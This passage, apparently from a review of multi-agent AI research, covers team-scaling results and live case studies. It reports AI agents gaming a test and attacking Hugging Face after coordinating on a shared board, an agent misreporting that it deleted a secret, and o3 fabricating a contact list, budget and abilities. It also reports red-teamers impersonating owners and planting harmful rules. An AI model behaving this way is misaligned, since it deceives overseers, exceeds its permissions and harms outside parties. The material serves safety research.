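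The same paper compares letting a single agent think longer with voting across several attempts, which can't remove errors that all the attempts share. If each attempt fails 20% of the time and 30% of that risk is shared, voting can't bring the failure rate below about 6%. With enough attempts, voting would still beat an agent whose failure rate levels off at 10% however long it thinks, but not one whose rate levels off at 3%. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) similarly finds that teams with a fixed budget gain or collapse depending on how many failures the agents share and how much information their messages lose.

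### Newer models and larger teams

In Kim and colleagues' results for three models from late 2025, single agents didn't always gain more from better models than teams did. If they had, teams would gradually become pointless. These were the success rates on the web research benchmark.

| Model | Single agent | Independent team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 45% | 35% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36% | 40% | 50% |
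| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 36% | 48% |

The best teams did 7%, 39% and 41% better than single agents with the three models, while the best kind of team gained only 9% on average with the older models. Both Gemini models did slightly better in independent teams than alone, despite that architecture's supposed 17-fold error amplification. Part of the gain comes from picking the best of four teams after seeing the results. The pattern also fits the 45% rule, since the two Gemini models had the most room to improve. All three models scored the same on the general index of ability that Kim and colleagues used, so a model's ability alone doesn't determine how much it gains from a team.

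A team with a suitable architecture can also cope with a weaker member. On the same benchmark, centralized teams of only GPT-5 agents scored 34%. The score fell to 21% when the much weaker GPT-5 nano was the orchestrator, and to 19% when GPT-5 nano agents were the workers. But a decentralized team of two GPT-5 agents and one GPT-5 nano scored 56%, compared with 50% for three GPT-5 agents. Agents in a decentralized team debate, so two strong ones can outvote a weak one. A centralized team depends on its orchestrator and on each worker doing its share of the job.

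Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and some got worse before reaching nine. Teams running on Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) attributes such declines to agents having to read more of one another's messages as teams grow. The paper presents a system called ScaleMAS, in which agents publish findings in a shared store and no agent assigns jobs or waits for a particular agent. Running on a small open model, ScaleMAS kept improving on the same web research benchmark up to 128 agents.

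ScaleMAS also tolerated a broken agent. Seven healthy agents scored 19.4%, and the score stayed the same when an eighth agent that failed at every step was added. But the broken agent received only error messages and published nothing, so the others had nothing false to read. An agent that published a plausible but wrong finding would be a harder test.

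## Agents left running in live environments

The agent teams that Kim and colleagues tested finished most benchmark tasks within a few dozen turns. Agents that run for weeks keep their notes, email accounts and contacts from one job to the next, so a mistake can outlast the job it arose in. Most of the evidence about such agents comes from accounts of a single group, often one that people were interfering with. These accounts can show that something is possible, but not how often it happens. In some, agents dropped a false belief within minutes or hours. In others, they held on to one for days, and these lasting beliefs were ones that no simple test could disprove.

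### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks with six agents in a live laboratory environment. Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn ran on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model, and Doug and Mira ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Each agent had its own virtual machine with permanent storage. The agents used email and the chat service Discord, and could edit any of their own files, including their memory and operating instructions.

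Twenty researchers tried to make the agents fail, for example by impersonating their owners or pressing them for private information. Several tried to impersonate an owner before one succeeded. The researchers wanted to find out which failures were possible and didn't record every unsuccessful attempt, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases. The agents were also less independent than the set-up suggests, because people started most of their actions and the scheduled tasks often failed to run.

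### Agreement without a second check

In one case, a researcher emailed Doug and Mira, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's email and Discord accounts. Both agents rightly disbelieved the email, but they confirmed their judgment with a reply from the owner's Discord account saying that all was well. An impostor in control of the account would have said the same. The agents then congratulated each other on Discord, and one called their agreement "good redundancy".

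This is closer to a correlated error than to an echo chamber, which is what Shapira and colleagues call it. Both agents ran on the same model and relied on the same bad check, and their agreement made them more confident in it. Nothing false spread between them, because the email was a trick and each agent had recognised it separately. If the owner had really lost his accounts, both would probably have gone on obeying whoever had taken them.

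Talking helped more when the two agents had acted differently. A researcher asked each of them to move a file, and Doug refused while Mira complied. When they later discussed the requests in a shared channel, Doug warned that the same person had asked them both. Mira agreed to stop complying and asked their owner for guidance.

Doug also taught Mira how to download research papers. The first instructions failed because Mira's machine had no browser and the website blocked its requests. The bad advice did little harm because Mira could test it. Mira tried each suggestion immediately and reported what went wrong, and the two soon found a link that worked.

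Two other cases show agents passing on harmful material. A researcher persuaded Ash to adopt a set of rules in a document that the researcher could still edit, then added harmful ones. Ash followed them and, without being told to, sent the document to Jarvis. Shapira and colleagues don't report that Jarvis obeyed the rules. After the two weeks ended, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it that a named person was dangerous and ordered it to spread the warning. Ash emailed the false accusation to its whole contact list. Because Ash was following an order, this case partly measures obedience, as with the claims that Xie and colleagues put in system instructions. An agent in another test recognised a fake system announcement as an attack and refused to pass it on.

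One error arose without anyone planning it. A researcher asked Ash to delete an email containing a secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it reset its own email software and reported that the secret was gone, although the message was still on the provider's server. It then wrote about the episode on Moltbook, a social network for agents. An agent outside the laboratory, apparently relying on that post, put Ash on a list of "arrests" for deleting confidential information without permission, which it called credential theft. The accusation was false, because the secret's owner had asked for the deletion.

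### The nine-day exchange

A researcher told the agents Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages with a comment and a follow-up question. The exchange lasted at least nine days. During that time, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a program to keep checking for new messages.

The exchange used only about 60,000 tokens. Some of the debates that Becker and colleagues ran used 50,000 on a single question. The instruction had no end point and neither agent set one, so the exchange could continue without either agent believing anything false.

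In an earlier attempt to start a loop, Flux did form a false belief. It mistook its own messages in the shared channel for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code so that the two could compare. Ash worked out what was happening but didn't intervene. Flux recovered by itself after about six minutes.

People misread these exchanges too. The researchers got the idea for the experiment when two agents seemed stuck in an endless conversation and their owner shut one down. It later turned out that a user had been prompting the agents every few messages.

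### A contact list that never existed

AI Village is a public project in which agents from different companies share a group chat and work towards goals such as raising money for charity. Each agent has its own computer and keeps its own memory. Visitors can join the chat, and the operator, AI Digest, sometimes intervenes. Nobody plants errors, so the project is better evidence of what agents do unprovoked than a red-teaming exercise is.

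In 2025, the agents chose to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes how part of their work came to center on a mailing list that did not exist.

1. OpenAI's o3 announced that it had a list of 93 contacts, although no such list existed.
2. It told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one with "Mailing-List-Export-93" in its name.
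3. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the contacts. Several people told them repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching.
4. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venues, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.
5. The agents finally accepted that there had never been a list.

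The second step probably did the most damage. Until then, the only evidence that the list existed was o3's claim. Afterwards there was also an empty file with a plausible name, which looked like a failed export. Failing to find the list couldn't show that it had never existed, since an agent would expect the same result if the list had been lost.

AI Digest reports that the other agents tended to take o3's statements at face value and write them into their memories. That might explain why the visitors' corrections had so little effect. In Serval's experiment, a correction worked when every later message repeated it, whereas an agent that reads a remark in a group chat may already have saved notes that contradict it. But AI Digest didn't test this explanation, and the recap doesn't say what finally changed the agents' minds.

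The agents ran for two hours a day, so the search took up to 32 hours of agent time. The event drew 23 people, but there is no way to tell how many more would have come without the search. Besides the list, o3 had made up a budget, which the agents used while looking for a venue until Sonnet learned that one place cost $7,500. o3 also falsely claimed it could make phone calls.

Useful information could fail to spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro made illustrations for the story and emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. AI Digest says it doesn't yet know why some things enter the group's memory and others don't.

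### Newer agents in the Village

According to the recap, the Claude models were much less prone to hallucination than o3, but they still invented a lot when the task changed. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* reports that four Claude models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors, and only a few dozen reached anyone because the agents had made up most of the addresses.

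More recent agents seem better organised. In another event-planning task, described in AI Digest's *Village Echoes*, the team included Claude Opus 4.8 and, later, Claude Fable 5. When a human asked the agents to remove duplication from their shared files, they immediately reduced the files to one authoritative document. This is a sensible precaution because corrections then have to be made in only one place. More than 50 people said they would attend the event, though some had probably heard about it from AI Digest's newsletter. None of this measures how often the newer agents hallucinate or believe one another's fabrications. A proper comparison would give old and new models the same task and the same false list.

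Memory is still a weak point. The Asterisk magazine article *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, which draws on the Village, explains that agents often catch a mistake within a session by checking their action logs. But after several rounds of summaries, only the conclusion is left, and the next agent accepts it. A GPT-5.4 agent in the Village wrote that stale information "bends shared understanding for everyone who reads it later".

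An agent can also save something to its memory with very little prompting. *The Best Lack All Conviction*, a blog post about a day in the Village, describes how a stranger asked Claude Opus 4.5 to remember a line of poetry because it would be important. The agent saved it under the heading "critical". The line was harmless, but a false fact might have entered its memory the same way.

### What spread in the Hugging Face incident

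In July 2026, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with many agents that were supposed to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages on a shared board, and about 700 went on to take part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

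Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes agents that reasoned they should continue because of "peers doing it". The agents spread a justification rather than a factual error. Their peers were doing it, so a fact-checker would have found nothing to correct.

It is hard to tell how much this justification mattered. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined in, but there is no comparison group of similar agents that never saw the board. Anderson notes that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat on their task, so they may have needed little persuading. OpenAI also believes that training agents to take orders from an orchestrator made them more willing to defer to one another. At least one agent refused, calling the activity malicious in reasoning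 quoted in a comment on the LessWrong page for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

The agents also spread a false belief that an automated judge would read the records of their work and reject answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check. The agents got the idea from a paper about the test, treated it as settled on the board, and passed it on to newcomers. They already had answers that would have earned full marks, yet they spent days looking for ways to fool the judge. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. Correcting the error might have prevented the attack, but the agents would still have cheated on the test.

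The agents quickly corrected another false claim on the board. Their virtual machines sometimes restarted without explanation, and one agent had wrongly predicted, from very little data, when the next wave of restarts would come. The agents had also dropped an earlier theory that memory errors were the cause, after many of them reported restarts that didn't fit it. They could observe restarts but not the scoring, which took place only after an agent had submitted its answer and stopped running. Several tried to learn how the scoring worked, but during the period under investigation the group never found out that the judge was imaginary.

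The investigators themselves faced the problem of trusting agents' summaries. They had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading because there were about 1,300 very long records and more than 70,000 messages and files. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about, some of which ran on the same model. The investigators checked what they could and expect other errors remain.

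### Ideas that ask to be passed on

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a controlled study, gives a more reassuring picture of how ideas spread. It tested ideas that lead agents who adopt them to pass them on. In one set of experiments, six agents worked on a programming project, and the researchers gave one of them an ideology to spread, such as concern for whales or the supremacy of AI over humans. They counted an agent as converted if it clearly promoted the ideology in its own memory file. Harmless ideas spread more easily than harmful ones. AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 but not among those on GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

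In the other experiments, agents met in pairs and lost their context after each meeting, so an idea could survive only in their files. If an agent passes an idea on in a fraction *p* of its meetings and has *n* meetings, it converts *np* others on average, and the idea keeps spreading if *np* is more than 1. For ideas that called for an action, *p* was 55% among agents that had saved the idea in their standing instructions, which they read automatically at the start of every session. It was 17% among those that had saved it in another file, mostly because they never brought it up again. For the idea to keep spreading, agents in the first group would need two meetings each, and those in the second would need six.

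Ideologies often changed as they spread. A message about America's technological dominance became a remark about agents' dependence on Linux, and the agents spread the new version just as readily.

The best defence was a short paragraph in an agent's instructions warning about self-spreading ideas. It gave near-total protection, even after the researchers tried to develop ideas that would get past it. Some warned agents persuaded the other agent to remove the idea from its files. Telling agents that they were on a social network also made them more suspicious. In real activity on Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to spread such ideas, but no evidence that any had been very successful.

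This warning might not have stopped the errors in the live cases, because it describes a recognisable pattern, a message that includes a request to pass it on. Neither the 93-person contact list nor the fact that other agents were attacking Hugging Face came with such a request. The agents in the July incident also shared a goal and gave one another practical help, whereas most of the agents in the experiments had no prior reason to want what the idea offered. Anderson suggests that the ease of stopping the spread in these tests may show how hard realistic spread is to simulate.

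### When agents belong to different organisations

AI Digest ran all of its agents, so it could tell them to stop looking for a venue, but no one had that power over both Ash and the agent with the list of arrests. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report that Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, sorts deployments by how much governance the agents have in common.

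| Type of governance | Who runs the agents | Who can act on a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | One organisation | That organisation, by itself |
| Federated | Several organisations under agreed rules | Each within its own systems, and all of them through the shared rules |
| Open environment | Anyone, with no central authority | Nobody alone, so controls depend on public infrastructure and collective action |

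Suppose the air-purifier company sends its report to a retailer, whose purchasing agent saves the false market total of €420 million. The company can correct its own notes but not the retailer's. If the two had a federated arrangement, the rules could require them to cite a source for every figure and send every correction to whoever received the original. If the company had published the report on the open internet, it wouldn't know which agents had copied the number.

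Reid and colleagues say that other controls depend on foundations that are still missing, including agent identity standards and better ways to evaluate multi-agent systems. Shapira and colleagues discuss a similar proposal by Chan and colleagues for shared infrastructure that would tie each action to an identifiable agent or person, oversee interactions, and help people report incidents and reverse harmful actions. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST made priorities of agent identity, authorisation and security.

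The Australian report compiles existing research and industry advice, and doesn't claim to test these controls. *Agents of Chaos* includes a small test of identity checks. When a researcher took the name of Ash's owner in a channel they had already been using to talk to Ash, Ash noticed that the account number didn't match and refused to obey. When the researcher used the same name in a new private channel, Ash accepted it. The permanent account number therefore helped only when the agent checked it, and the test covered only one agent on one platform.

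An organisation can give its own agents the warning that Papadopoulos and colleagues tested, or tell them to treat outside messages as untrusted, without anyone else's agreement. But the experiments didn't involve organisations with competing interests, or ordinary factual errors such as a wrong market total. Neither Papadopoulos and colleagues nor Shapira and colleagues tested whether a correction can reach another organisation's memory after a false claim has entered it.
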